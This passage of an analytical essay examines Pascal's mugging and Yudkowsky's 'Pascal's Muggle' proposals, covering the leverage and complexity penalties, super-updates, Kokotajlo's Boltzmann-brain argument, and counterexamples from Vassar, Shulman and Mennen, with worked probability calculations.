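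An earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, describes a case in which a supposedly tiny chance was not tiny. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that nuclear chain reactions might make atomic weapons possible, and with help from his friend Isidor Rabi he tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to take the matter seriously. Fermi thought the possibility remote, but when Rabi asked what he meant, he said about ten per cent. Yudkowsky agrees that people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certain to fail, but he objects to people calling a chance tiny without having estimated it.

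### Paying a mugger you do not believe

None of this helps with a googolplex lives, or with the 3↑↑↑3 lives the mugger offers in Yudkowsky's second version of the alley scene. But Yudkowsky noticed, apparently while working on the post, that the agent's decision doesn't depend only on whether it believes the offer.

In this version the sky opens, and the passer-by tells the mugger that the probability of his honesty is "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope". The passer-by then hands over the five dollars. When the mugger asks why, the passer-by explains that on waking that morning they would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing such a thing. The sight therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 10⁹, which raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to 10⁹/N. The expected number of lives saved by paying is

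10⁹/N × N = 10⁹

Five dollars is an excellent price for saving a billion lives in expectation, even though the passer-by is almost certain that the money will save nobody.

N cancels because the penalty divides the probability by N and the stakes multiply it by N, so the importance of paying depends only on the strength of the evidence. If the mugger had offered 3↑↑↑4 lives and opened the same hole in the sky, the passer-by would have given the same weight to paying. Evidence ten times as strong would have made paying ten times as important. The agent ignores the size of the number the mugger names, which is sensible because a stranger can name any number he likes.

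Both of Yudkowsky's defences follow from a single formula, though he does not write it down. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the evidence. With prior odds of 1/N, the posterior probability is L / (L + N), so

expected lives saved = N × L / (N + L)

When N is much smaller than L, the result is close to N. When N is much larger than L, it is close to L. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion:

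| Lives at stake (N) | Probability that the offer is honest | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000 |
| One billion | 50% | 500 million |
| One trillion | about 0.1% | about 999 million |
| A googolplex | 10^(9 − 10¹⁰⁰) | one billion |

The formula helps answer a complaint by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017), he argues that you are doing something wrong if calculating a larger impact does not make you more excited about an opportunity. When we can check the mathematics, we should care much more about saving 20,000 birds than about saving 2,000. An agent with a leverage penalty does care more about larger numbers of birds, until the number becomes too large relative to the strength of its evidence.

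### Why Yudkowsky was not satisfied

Yudkowsky called this reasoning "a bit suspicious" and overly clever, though less stupid than the original Muggle's because the passer-by at least reacts to the evidence. It made him nervous that the passer-by would pay to save 3↑↑↑3 people while believing the money had a probability of about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 of doing any good.

The gap between action and belief is worse in physics, because people want true beliefs about dark energy whether or not any decision depends on them. Multiplying by N gives the physicist who rejected the dark-energy equations a reason to help prevent a catastrophe on Earth, since doing so now has a high expected value. But the probability that the equations are true, and that a googolplex lives therefore depend on us, is as tiny as before. The physicist would still reject either the equations or their consequences.

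Other people's beliefs also pose a problem for the leverage penalty. One commenter asked about bystanders in the next street, who can see the torn sky and might overhear the offer. They have no leverage, so the penalty doesn't seem to apply to them, and they can believe the mugger. But if one of them steps forward to help, the probability of success should fall by a factor of 3↑↑↑3. Two people with the same evidence would then disagree almost as much as possible about whether a stranger will press a button. A reply suggested treating the leverage penalty as a special case of a penalty on location, which would make it improbable for anyone to be on that street.

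A billion expected lives are also worth far more than five dollars, so the mugger could have demanded the passer-by's house and savings. He does not even need to open the sky, because a conjuring trick with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes his offer worth a thousand expected lives.

### The haggler's penny

The mugger can get money without the trick. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, he offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars and shows no evidence. The passer-by assigns the offer a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger points out that five dollars would then save one life on average, which is a good price. The passer-by knows of charities that do better but likes to do some good on a smaller scale, and asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny. The mugger agrees. The new offer has a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so it again saves one life on average, and the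 passer-by hands over the penny.

The haggling divided both the price and the number of people by 500, but the expected benefit stayed the same because the prior probability falls in exact proportion to the number of people promised. The defect of such a prior is that a stranger with nothing but a story can offer more expected benefit per dollar than any charity.

One commenter objected that the passer-by seems to use 1/N as the probability after hearing the offer, when it should be the prior. The offer is itself some evidence. If only one stranger in a million would make such an offer falsely, hearing it could raise the expected benefit from one life to as many as a million.

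This prior also makes the expected number of lives saved infinite. An agent has to consider a 1/N chance of saving N people, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, and so on forever, and each possibility adds one expected life. Another commenter noted that these probabilities cannot form a proper prior, because the sum of 1/N over all positive whole numbers is infinite.

### Both penalties together

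To fix this, Yudkowsky also keeps the complexity penalty, so before any evidence arrives, an offer that takes K bits to describe is worth only 2⁻ᴷ of an expected life. In a suitable programming language, the values of 2⁻ᴷ for all possible programs sum to at most 1, so all such offers together are worth at most one expected life. After evidence that had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, they are worth at most a billion. Each action's expected utility is therefore finite, at least when utility is a count of lives.

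The two penalties have different origins, and one commenter called their combination a kludge that patches over a fault in either probability theory or decision theory. Yudkowsky asked whether a single reality could match both, and found a candidate in the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would have a share of reality equal to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its program, split equally among its parts. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts, each part would get 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's share. Yudkowsky called what was being shared "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he was confused about it.

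A commenter with a background in physics replied that nobody can test such a picture, so it can't justify a rule for making decisions. Yudkowsky answered that he was using it to show the two penalties are consistent, and did not claim it was true. The picture does deal with the bystanders, since everyone in a large universe has the same small share. But another commenter worked out that this kind of prior favours universes packed with minds like ours. Our own universe is mostly empty space, so an agent with this prior would tend to conclude that it lives in a simulation.

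Yudkowsky did not go back and check what the second penalty does to the passer-by who pays after the sky opens. The calculation is easy to supply. Suppose the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, which is generous to him, and the torn sky again has a likelihood ratio of at most 10⁹. The expected number of lives saved is then

2⁻¹⁰⁰/N × 10⁹ × N ≈ 8 × 10⁻²²

or roughly 10⁻²¹ of a life. The passer-by keeps the five dollars. If they would pay that much for a thousandth of a life, the torn sky is enough only when the story takes no more than about 40 bits. A 100-bit story would need evidence of about 10²⁷ to one. So the complexity penalty that stops the haggler also stops the payment that made the agent look less like a Muggle.

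Stronger evidence helps, but only up to a point. Suppose the mugger rearranges the planets, observatories confirm it, and the passer-by becomes sure that he is a Matrix Lord. What remains in doubt is his honesty. A liar with no googolplex people to save offers no leverage, so his prior has no factor of 1/N. If the honest version takes K bits to specify and the dishonest version takes J bits, and both predict the same wonders, the odds between them stay at

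(2⁻ᴷ/N) / 2⁻ᴶ = 2^(J − K) / N

Multiplying by N gives an expected benefit of at most about 2^(J − K) lives. If the two versions are equally simple, this bound is about one life, and five dollars is a fair price. If honesty takes ten more bits to specify, the bound is about a thousandth of a life, and if dishonesty takes ten more, it is about a thousand lives. The decision then depends on whether a truthful Matrix Lord or a lying one has the shorter description. Moving more planets will not change it unless the mugger can do something a liar could not imitate.

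## Second reply: reconsider the prior when the evidence arrives

So far the passer-by has kept the same prior and only multiplied it by the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky doubts he would do the same. Near the end of *Pascal's Muggle*, he imagines himself in the passer-by's place. He refuses to pay, sees the sky open, and decides that his prior was probably a mistake. He prefers this reply to paying while certain that the mugger is lying, although he knows it breaks the rules of probability.

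### "You turned into a cat"

The mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and Yudkowsky turns him down. The mugger asks whether this means he puts the chance of an honest offer at about 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky says his refusal implies that he does, since the offer would be worth taking at any much higher probability.

The mugger then asks how a human brain could be so sure of anything, and whether Yudkowsky could make 3↑↑↑3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but he still won't pay. If human error were a reason to raise the probability of every claim, the probabilities of rival claims would add up to more than 1. In a lottery with a hundred million tickets and one winner, each ticket has one chance in a hundred million. Nobody could make a hundred million statements with only one mistake, but a player who therefore gave every ticket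 one chance in a million would assign a total probability of 100. Yudkowsky concludes that a claim has to meet some condition before anyone needs to worry that they dismissed it too confidently.

This reasoning is sound for lottery tickets, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. The probabilities of rival claims can add up to 1 even if a few are fairly large, and a complexity penalty gives the larger shares to claims with short descriptions, such as the mugger's. Yudkowsky's figure depends on his other reason, which is that expected utilities will not converge without it.

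When the sky opens, Yudkowsky tells the mugger, "You turned into a cat," which he calls a private joke. In his Harry Potter fan fiction, Harry watches Professor McGonagall turn into a cat and realises that the physics he has learned can't be right. Yudkowsky says he will have to rethink a lot of things, and promises to listen carefully to any explanation of why his prior was wrong. He hands over the five dollars and asks whether he can pay another twenty and make some requests of his own.

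"Pascal's Muggle" calls this kind of change of mind a super-update. Suppose you put the odds against a claim at a quadrillion to one, then see evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Bayes' rule leaves the odds at a million to one against. In a super-update, you decide that the quadrillion was a mistake and ask what the odds should have been. The passer-by who pays in proportion to the evidence still thinks the money will almost certainly save nobody. After a super-update, the agent pays because it takes the offer seriously, so its actions and beliefs agree again.

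### Why a good prior should rarely meet such evidence

Yudkowsky gives calibration as one reason to revise the prior. An agent is well calibrated if the claims it gives a probability of 10% are true about one time in ten, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to one. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky would ask instead whether the evidence is weaker than it seems, and whether the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was badly calibrated. He argues that an agent with good priors should not be in this position until it is ten billion days old, or about 27 million years.

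He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it is short. If the likelihood ratio is 10¹⁰, then E has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ when H is false, so

P(E) ≤ P(H) + P(E | not-H) ≤ 10⁻¹⁰⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰

An agent with one chance a day to see such evidence will see it by accident about once in ten billion days, and far less often because H is true. Over an eighty-year life, the chance of seeing it is about three in a million. People misjudge probabilities much more often than that, so if E does appear, the most likely explanation is that the agent had one of its numbers wrong.

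The argument applies only to a claim "distinguished enough to be written down in advance". Yudkowsky added the last two words after a commenter brought up dice rolls in the board game Risk. Any exact sequence of 129 rolls of a die has a prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet players who record one have no reason to conclude that they had misjudged the dice. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had picked out that sequence before the game. Similarly, in Xu's example, hearing his name overcomes a low prior without giving anyone a reason to revise their view of how common the name is. But if a stranger had written "Mark Xu" on a card before Xu gave his name, the match would call for an explanation.

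It also matters how many people might have seen the evidence. If eight billion people each have one opportunity a day, an accident with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ happens almost once a day on average. So people who read about such an accident in a newspaper have no reason to revise their priors, though the person it happened to has more reason to question theirs.

Even for that person, the calculation shows only that something was probably wrong, but not what it was. The chance of a hoax is hard to estimate, and someone who put it at one in ten billion could easily be off by a factor of a thousand. But for the claim to be as likely as not, the prior would have to be off by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. Calibration therefore gives the agent more reason to doubt the evidence than to believe the mugger.

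A prior based on a complexity penalty can be wrong by a factor as large as 10⁹⁰. Yudkowsky would ask whether the scenario was "really as complex, or unnatural, as I thought". Someone who thinks a scenario takes 400 bits to describe, when 60 are enough, has set its prior too low by a factor of 2³⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰².

But that correction makes no difference to a leverage penalty for a googolplex lives, because it only changes the exponent from −10¹⁰⁰ to −10¹⁰⁰ + 102. To take the mugger seriously, the agent has to drop the penalty altogether. The penalty rests on a counting argument and on the assumption that the agent is a random draw from everyone who exists, and a hole in the sky is not obviously evidence against either. Other reasons to doubt the penalty's assumptions apply just as well before the sky opens.

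### Could an ordinary update do the same?

Several commenters thought that such a change of mind needed no special rule. One said that anyone who sees a person turn into a cat has to reconsider physics, chemistry and biology, because those made the event seem so improbable. Another gave an example in which one kind of universe starts with a 60% probability, a second with 30%, and many others with tiny probabilities. If the transformation rules out the first two, the others have to share all the probability, and one of them might jump from almost nothing to 5%.

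This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and it explains how an agent could come to believe in Matrix Lords. However, ruling out the most probable hypotheses multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining ones by the same factor, provided that they predict the evidence equally well. As with the rearranged planets, the version of the story in which the mugger is honest becomes no more probable relative to the version in which the mugger is lying. An ordinary update can therefore change an agent's whole picture of physics, but Yudkowsky needs the super-update to make the mugger's promise believable.

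### The theorem and the lemma

His other reason for allowing such revisions is that standard Bayesian theory assumes reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of their own beliefs, and no real reasoner is.

Suppose a colleague shows you a statement X and asks how likely it is to follow from some mathematical axioms you accept. You can't tell, so you say 50%. Your colleague then shows you a lemma Y, which looks like a consequence of the axioms and obviously implies X. You now give 90% to X and Y both being true. That is higher than the 50% you gave to X alone, which is impossible for consistent beliefs, because X and Y can't both be true unless X is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. But if your colleague asks about X again, you will say 91%, which is consistent with your 90% for X and Y together.

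The axioms and the rest of the world have not changed. If X does follow from the axioms, a logically omniscient reasoner would have given it a probability of 1 from the start. You have learned something about what your own beliefs imply. Yudkowsky thinks the same thing happens under the torn sky, where he discovers that his old beliefs never justified such a low prior.

The commenter who had brought up Risk saw nothing unusual in the theorem example. A lemma is new information, and so is a question. If someone asks you whether the president is still breathing, you should become slightly less sure that he is, because something may have prompted them to ask. The theorem works the same way. Suppose you see a 40% chance that your colleague will find a convincing lemma, which would raise your confidence in the theorem to 91%, and a 60% chance of no lemma, which would lower it to about 23%. The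 weighted average is about 50%, so you can correctly say 50% at first and 91% after seeing the lemma.

If this reading of the example is correct, it doesn't help Yudkowsky. An agent's present probability has to be an average of the probabilities it would have after each thing it might learn, and the mugger can use that requirement to get the money.

### The mugger's comeback

Yudkowsky only imagines the scene with the torn sky. When it ends, he and the mugger are still standing in the alley. The mugger points out that Yudkowsky has just imagined taking him seriously, and infers from this how probable Yudkowsky must now think the offer is. He calls this the method of imaginary updates.

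Yudkowsky had learned the method from Jaynes and used it himself. For example, you can ask how many heads in a row you would have to see before you thought a coin was as likely as not to have two heads. If the answer is ten, your prior odds must be about 1 to 1,000, because ten heads favour a two-headed coin by 1,024 to one.

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked how many breakdowns of the Large Hadron Collider would make him wonder whether it could destroy the world. The idea was that if a working collider would kill everyone, the only people left to observe it would be those who had seen it fail. Suppose that a harmless collider fails one time in five. Someone who puts the odds against disaster at a billion to one should then need 13 failures in a row to reach even odds, and someone who would get there after five must have started at about 3,000 to one. Yudkowsky's answers were inconsistent. MinibearRex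 (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, describes Yudkowsky's post about this as an illustration of "inconsistent probability assignments". In 2013 Yudkowsky suspected that his tendency to make super-updates was partly to blame.

The mugger's argument follows from the law of total probability. Let H be the claim that the offer is honest, and let E be the sight of the sky splitting open. Then

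P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) ≥ P(E) × P(H | E)

Suppose the sky has a one-in-a-billion chance of splitting, and seeing it split would make you only 1% confident that the mugger is honest. Then your probability that he is honest, P(H), is already at least 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹¹. If he has offered to save a googolplex lives, paying him now saves at least 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 11) lives in expectation, so you should pay without waiting for the sky to split.

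In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the mugger accepts a much lower figure, based on a limit of 10^(10²⁶) to one on the evidence a person can receive in a lifetime. If evidence within that limit would persuade Yudkowsky, the offer must already have a probability of at least about 10^(−10²⁶), and multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 lives still gives an unimaginably large expected benefit.

The argument shows that an agent can't consistently hold a prior of 1/N, a one-in-a-billion chance that the sky will split, and a 1% belief in the mugger once it has. One of the three has to change, and the agent has a choice:

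| What the agent changes | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its prior for an honest offer | At least 10⁻¹¹ | It pays at once, without any evidence |
| Its belief in the offer after the sky splits | At most 10⁹/N | It remains a Muggle |
| The chance that the sky will split | At most 100/N | It has to trust its eyes at odds of about N to one |

The mugger assumes that it is the prior that has to change, but the rules of probability don't say so.

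The figure of 1% is also open to question. One commenter noted that after the sky splits, the most likely explanations give you reasons to pay that don't depend on saving a googolplex lives. If you are dreaming, paying the five dollars costs you nothing. If the stranger really is a Matrix Lord, it may be wise to do what he asks, whatever he plans to do for anyone else. Your willingness to pay therefore doesn't show how strongly you believe his promise. Yudkowsky did not rely on this argument, because he thought he really would question his prior.

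### A comparison with Boltzmann brains

In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a version that doesn't require naming a percentage, which he called the argument from hypothetical updates. In his scenario, the mugger pulls you through what appears to be a portal to another dimension, and you spend several days there on an adventure with him. Kokotajlo asks whether you would then think it more likely that the mugger has been telling the truth or that you are a Boltzmann brain with false memories of the trip.

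Let T be the hypothesis that he is telling the truth, B the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain, and E the experience of the adventure. If you would find T more likely than B, and you follow Bayes' rule, then your present probabilities must satisfy

P(T) × P(E | T) > P(B) × P(E | B)

Kokotajlo takes P(B) to be about e^(−10⁶⁶), a physicist's estimate of the chance that a given piece of matter will form a brain in exactly your state. He puts the chance that such a brain would have these particular experiences at about 2^(−10¹²). Since P(E | T) is at most 1, P(T) must be greater than the product of these two numbers, about 10^(−4.3 × 10⁶⁵).

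That probability is extremely small, but Kokotajlo's mugger offers to save 10^(10^(10¹⁰)) lives. The exponent is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so subtracting 4.3 × 10⁶⁵ from it makes no noticeable difference. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who feels sure of not being a Boltzmann brain can substitute a whole star system that formed by chance, with a probability of perhaps e^(−10¹⁰⁰). Even at that probability, an offer of a googolplex lives is worth about 10^(5.7 × 10⁹⁹) lives in expectation.

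According to Kokotajlo, the only alternative for someone who updates in the normal way is to keep thinking the mugger's story less likely than a Boltzmann brain, even after a lifetime of adventures that match the mugger's predictions exactly. That sounds absurd, but a Muggle doesn't have to believe in Boltzmann brains. As in the alley, it can accept the mugger's powers and reject only his promise, since he could have provided the same adventures while lying about it.

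The argument is more damaging to someone who admits that the adventure would fully convince them. Kokotajlo also points out that the argument can be repeated for one outlandish story after another. He uses it as one of several reasons to expect that, for an agent that rules nothing out, the value of possible outcomes will grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

### Does the evidence have to be real?

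Yudkowsky refuses the mugger's second demand too. When the mugger accuses him of being logically incoherent, he agrees, but thinks this is acceptable in someone without infinite computing power. The mugger complains that this could excuse anything, and Yudkowsky offers the theorem as a specific case in which limited reasoning leads to this result. For a super-update, he says, "you have to really actually show me the evidence", and imagining it is not enough. He adds that only an incoherent agent would ever say this.

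The rule makes some sense, because anyone can ask you to imagine evidence for anything, and you can't re-examine every hypothesis you have dismissed. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and considering each one as a hypothesis for one second would take about 4 × 10²² years. Strong real evidence is rare, so it is a good guide to which dismissed hypotheses deserve another look. A real Matrix Lord could also answer questions and explain the physics of his own world. His explanations might give Yudkowsky an argument he could not have found for himself, as the lemma did for the mathematician.

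But Yudkowsky hands over the five dollars because of the torn sky, before the mugger has explained anything, and he already knows what a torn sky would look like and how he would respond. A lemma is different, because you can't imagine a particular lemma in full without already having it. Yudkowsky can't appeal to the need to ration attention either, since the mugger has already made him think about this hypothesis at length.

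He is also inconsistent about inferring priors from behavior. He infers a prior of 1 in 3↑↑↑3 from his refusal to pay in the alley, but he won't let the mugger infer a different prior from his own willingness to pay after the sky tears open.

He could have given a more principled answer by distinguishing between what he would believe and what he now thinks he ought to believe. If you know that a drug would convince you that you can fly, you don't have to conclude that you probably could fly if you took it. In the mugger's formula, P(H | E) is your present judgement of how likely the offer is to be honest if the sky splits. You can substitute a forecast of your future opinion for that judgement only if you trust that opinion.

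Yudkowsky could therefore predict that seeing the torn sky would convince him, and consistently hold that he would be wrong to be convinced. He could then keep his tiny prior and refuse to pay the five dollars. But he would have to regard the super-update as something like the effect of a drug, although he proposed it as the sensible way to react.

### An agent that sees the revision coming

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should have both the leverage and complexity penalties, and be able to reconsider its prior when it finds strong evidence for something it thought absurdly improbable. A commenter asked why the AI would keep that ability. Before any apparent miracle occurs, the AI assigns an infinitesimal probability to a real one and a meaningful probability to hallucinations and false sensor data. If it can modify itself, it therefore has a reason to commit now to treating every apparent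 miracle as a hallucination.

By its own figures, the agent should make sure now that it won't be able to pay if the sky splits, because it knows it will feel differently then. Suppose the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify and the agent applies both penalties. The sky has a one-in-a-billion chance of splitting, so a policy of paying five dollars whenever it does has an expected cost of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dollars. The expected number of lives saved is at most N × 2⁻¹⁰⁰/N, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the policy costs more than 10²¹ dollars per life.

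With a leverage penalty alone, the policy of paying five dollars looks like a bargain, since it could save one life in expectation. But the agent would still want to limit in advance what it might give up. On its present view, obeying the mugger after the sky tears open is worth about a billion lives. After a super-update that leaves it 1% confident in the mugger, obedience will seem to be worth 1% of a googolplex lives, and the agent would sacrifice a trillion real people if he asked.

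The harm from being wrong also depends on how often miracles are fake. Another commenter noted that someone who dismisses a hole in the sky as a probable hallucination will lose out in the very unlikely case that it is real, but will do much better if their drink contains LSD. A hallucinated or fraudulent Matrix Lord might also ask a person for everything they own.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule does not normally have this problem. It agrees in advance with the conclusions it will draw from each possible piece of evidence, so it has no reason to prevent them. An agent that will later abandon its present conditional beliefs may also accept bets that are sure to lose money overall. Any formal theory of such revisions has to deal with this difficulty.

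Yudkowsky replied to the commenter's point about vast numbers of people inside hypothetical computers, but not to the question about self-binding. He could have answered that an agent may suspect its prior is wrong and want to keep the chance to correct it. But that suspicion, like ordinary doubt about the leverage penalty, is a reason to pay before the sky opens. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the revised view is right gives the offer a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻¹⁷ today. If the agent gives the revised view no weight, it should bind itself against paying later. The mugger can always ask how likely the prior is to be wrong, and an agent that wants to refuse now but stay free to pay later has to avoid putting any number on that chance.

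In the post, Yudkowsky called the super-update "a tad underspecified". A commenter thought the proposal depended on this step and asked whether he had worked out more than he was saying. He had not, and he agreed the idea was very underspecified, though he thought the same was true of almost everything then known about how limited reasoners should handle uncertainty about logic. He was no longer sure an AI would need the super-update.

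## Scenarios the leverage penalty does not cover, 2007 to 2022

Yudkowsky needed the super-update only because the leverage penalty sets the prior for vast influence at 1/N. In a comment under *Pascal's Muggle*, Hanson agreed that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to think of more scenarios that would upset it. People had been doing so since 2007. In each scenario, one choice matters enormously and the counting argument does not bring the expected stakes back down. An agent that takes such a scenario seriously can learn that it has vast influence, so it is not a Muggle, but a mugger can also use the scenario to ask it for money.

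### The factory farm

Michael Vassar gave an early example in the 2007 thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, where he had also endorsed Hanson's suggestion. He wrote that instead of threatening to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm of 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs outside our universe. This threat is worse if each pig's suffering adds to the total.

The counting argument assumes that you could just as well have been one of the N people under control, which makes you unlikely to be the one person in control. But it is not obvious that you could have been a pig. If the draw includes only the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived, the probability of being the one the mugger approaches is about 10⁻¹¹, however many pigs he threatens. Overcoming that takes 37 bits of evidence, and the torn sky alone provides 30. The same 37-bit penalty applies if he is bluffing, so that explanation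 no longer has an N-to-one advantage over his being serious. Evidence can therefore make the threat believable. But even if the story takes another 100 bits to describe, the expected number of pigs is 2⁻¹³⁷ × 3↑↑↑↑↑3, which is still unimaginably large, so the agent should pay before it sees any evidence.

A later commenter in the thread explained that the penalty works only if ethics and self-location use the same measure. You have to count the same things when you add up the harm as when you ask who you might have been. Another commenter asked whether limiting the mismatch would be enough. If a threat to N pigs is at most B times as probable as a threat to N people, the expected harm falls from about N to about B. That would work if B were small, but the commenter did not suggest how to show that it is.

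### Offers made in series

A commenter under the 2013 post imagined a Matrix Lord who runs a huge number of simulations of human civilisation, one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars, choosing people who will almost certainly refuse. Anyone who pays will prevent one speck of dust from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations.

The commenter estimated that perhaps one person in a billion in such a world can affect a colossal number of others. Overcoming those odds takes only 30 bits of evidence, which a single sight of the torn sky could supply. Even without any evidence, a googolplex specks divided by a billion is far too many to ignore. The commenter argued that if such worlds have a total probability of more than one in a googolplex, refusing the offer lowers expected utility, and that more likely the expected utilities don't converge.

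The counting argument limits people with this much influence to 100 in a googolplex by assuming that any event depends on the decisions of no more than about ten people. That assumption can fail in a long series of simulations. The Matrix Lord may have offered to prevent the same speck for everyone he approached in the previous googolplex simulations, and any of them could have stopped it by paying. Each of them then has a googolplex specks at stake, as long as the others refuse. If every offer concerned different specks, each person would face about a billionth of a googolplex of them, which is more than would fit into a human life.

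Shared responsibility also makes the example less worrying. If all the people he approaches reason alike and all of them pay, they spend at least five dollars per simulation to prevent one speck in each, which is a terrible deal. The offer looks good only to an agent that assumes everyone else will refuse.

### One victim

The mugger could also threaten to torture a single person for 3↑↑↑3 years. Only two people are involved, so if you are equally likely to be either, you have a one in two chance of being the one who decides. One bit of evidence is then enough to overcome the leverage penalty, while the harm is as large as before. A commenter in the 2007 thread suggested a related threat against a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but added that in such a world you should perhaps expect to be a figment inside the giant mind.

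Yudkowsky's 2013 version of the counting argument can cover the long torture because, as he notes, it can count causal nodes (individual events in a network of causes and effects) instead of people. In any finite network, at most about 100/N of the nodes can be in a unique position to affect N others. Torture that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least that many events, and so does the life of an enormous factory farm. The decision to pay is again one event among N, so the full penalty applies. The penalty still doesn't cover the giant mind if its great value comes from something other than its size.

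But this version requires you to reason as if you might have been any event in the universe, including a moment in a pig's life. Observing that you are not in a pig's life is then evidence.

### The missing label

Carl Shulman, the researcher who had asked why an AI would not bind itself against future super-updates, used this kind of evidence in the same comment. He described a world with four features:

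- It is small enough not to contain absurd numbers of Boltzmann brains.
- It is possible to build hypercomputers, machines more powerful than any ordinary computer could be, though only by complicated artificial means.
- These machines run arbitrarily many happy lives. The beings who live them are animals, or humanlike beings with a label floating before their eyes that tells them they are in a hypercomputer simulation.
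- The lives are no less real or valuable because there are so many of them.

The number of lives has no upper limit, and someone without a label is one of a handful among N. Shulman thought the combination very improbable, given what we know about physics, but not astronomically so. He thought it unreasonable to give the combination an infinitesimal probability and then jump to an ordinary one after learning that hypercomputers are possible.

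Yudkowsky defended the jump by arguing that if N beings see a label and you don't, its absence is evidence with a likelihood ratio of about N, so an enormous update is as reasonable as that ratio. Shulman asked why the scenario's prior should be infinitesimal rather than just very low. Yudkowsky replied that the world itself is only very unlikely, because its laws take a certain number of bits to describe. Being one of the few in that world without a label is infinitesimally unlikely, but the missing label is strong enough evidence to offset this.

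Shulman replied that almost any action would then have a cosmically large expected payoff, because there is always some probability that the four conditions hold. The agent doesn't need to meet a mugger, since it has never seen a label.

Yudkowsky wrote that this "does sound like a problem." He had not considered that a finite set of axioms could produce unlimited likelihood ratios about a person's exact situation. He felt that this ought to violate Hanson's principle, but could not say how. He suggested that the missing label might count against the whole scenario, because people without labels are a tiny fraction of its population, but he noticed that this seemed to lead to the doomsday argument. In 2007 a commenter had made the same point about the version in which the victims know they are powerless, arguing that a prior that rules it out would have to accept the doomsday argument.

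A simple calculation shows why Yudkowsky's two suggestions conflict. Let w be the prior probability of Shulman's world, and suppose that it contains N people with labels and one without. The alternative is an ordinary world with one person and no labels. The probability that you are the unlabelled person in Shulman's world then depends on how you locate yourself:

| Rule for self-location | Before you look for a label | After you see none |
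|---|---|---|
| You are a random draw from the people in whichever world is real | about w/N | about w/N |
| A world is also more probable in proportion to its population | about 1/N | w |

Only the second rule produces the enormous update that Yudkowsky first defended. Once the agent notices that it has no label, the leverage penalty is gone, and the expected number of lives at stake is w × N. The first rule produces no such update, because a missing label is fully expected in the ordinary world. The penalty remains, but the agent is still a Muggle and has to accept the doomsday argument.

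As Shulman pointed out, Hanson accepts a version of the second rule, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption. It makes a possible world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it with your experiences. A world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you therefore gains a factor of 3↑↑↑3. If a world has one copy of you, who can affect 3↑↑↑↑3 creatures with different experiences, the rule leaves its probability unchanged however many creatures there are. But on Hanson's view, for every world in which you alone can help N creatures, there may be an equally simple one with N copies of you facing ordinary choices, and that world is N times as probable. Ordinary choices can then matter as much as the mugger's offer. This works only when there are as many copies in one world as creatures in the other. In Shulman's example the creatures vastly outnumber the copies, so the mugger's offer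 would still outweigh ordinary choices.

### Many copies of you

In December 2017 Alex Mennen, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed a case in which all 3↑↑↑3 potential victims are copies of you. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary person approaches one copy, describes his powers without offering evidence, and asks for five dollars. If that copy refuses, he kills all the rest. None of the others experiences or hallucinates anything similar.

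The copy who meets the Matrix Lord is one in 3↑↑↑3, as rare as the leverage penalty requires. But Mennen argued that an agent should choose a policy before it considers which copy it is, and then follow that policy. All the copies share the policy, so whichever one the Matrix Lord approaches will carry it out. The hypothesis doesn't require any coincidence about which copy he approaches, so its prior can't be as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, a policy of paying is worth far more than five dollars. Meeting a mugger may be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, since almost no copy would meet one if it were true, but this doesn't change the policy, because the agent chose it before it had the evidence.

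Commenters objected that Mennen had left out the cost of the policy in other worlds of the same size. Suppose there are N copies of you and no Matrix Lords, but ordinary fraudsters approach one copy in ten billion. A policy of paying then wastes five dollars N × 10⁻¹⁰ times. If a life is worth ten million dollars, r is the probability of Mennen's hypothesis and f that of the world with only fraudsters, paying is the better policy when

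r × N × 10⁷ > f × N × 10⁻¹⁰ × 5

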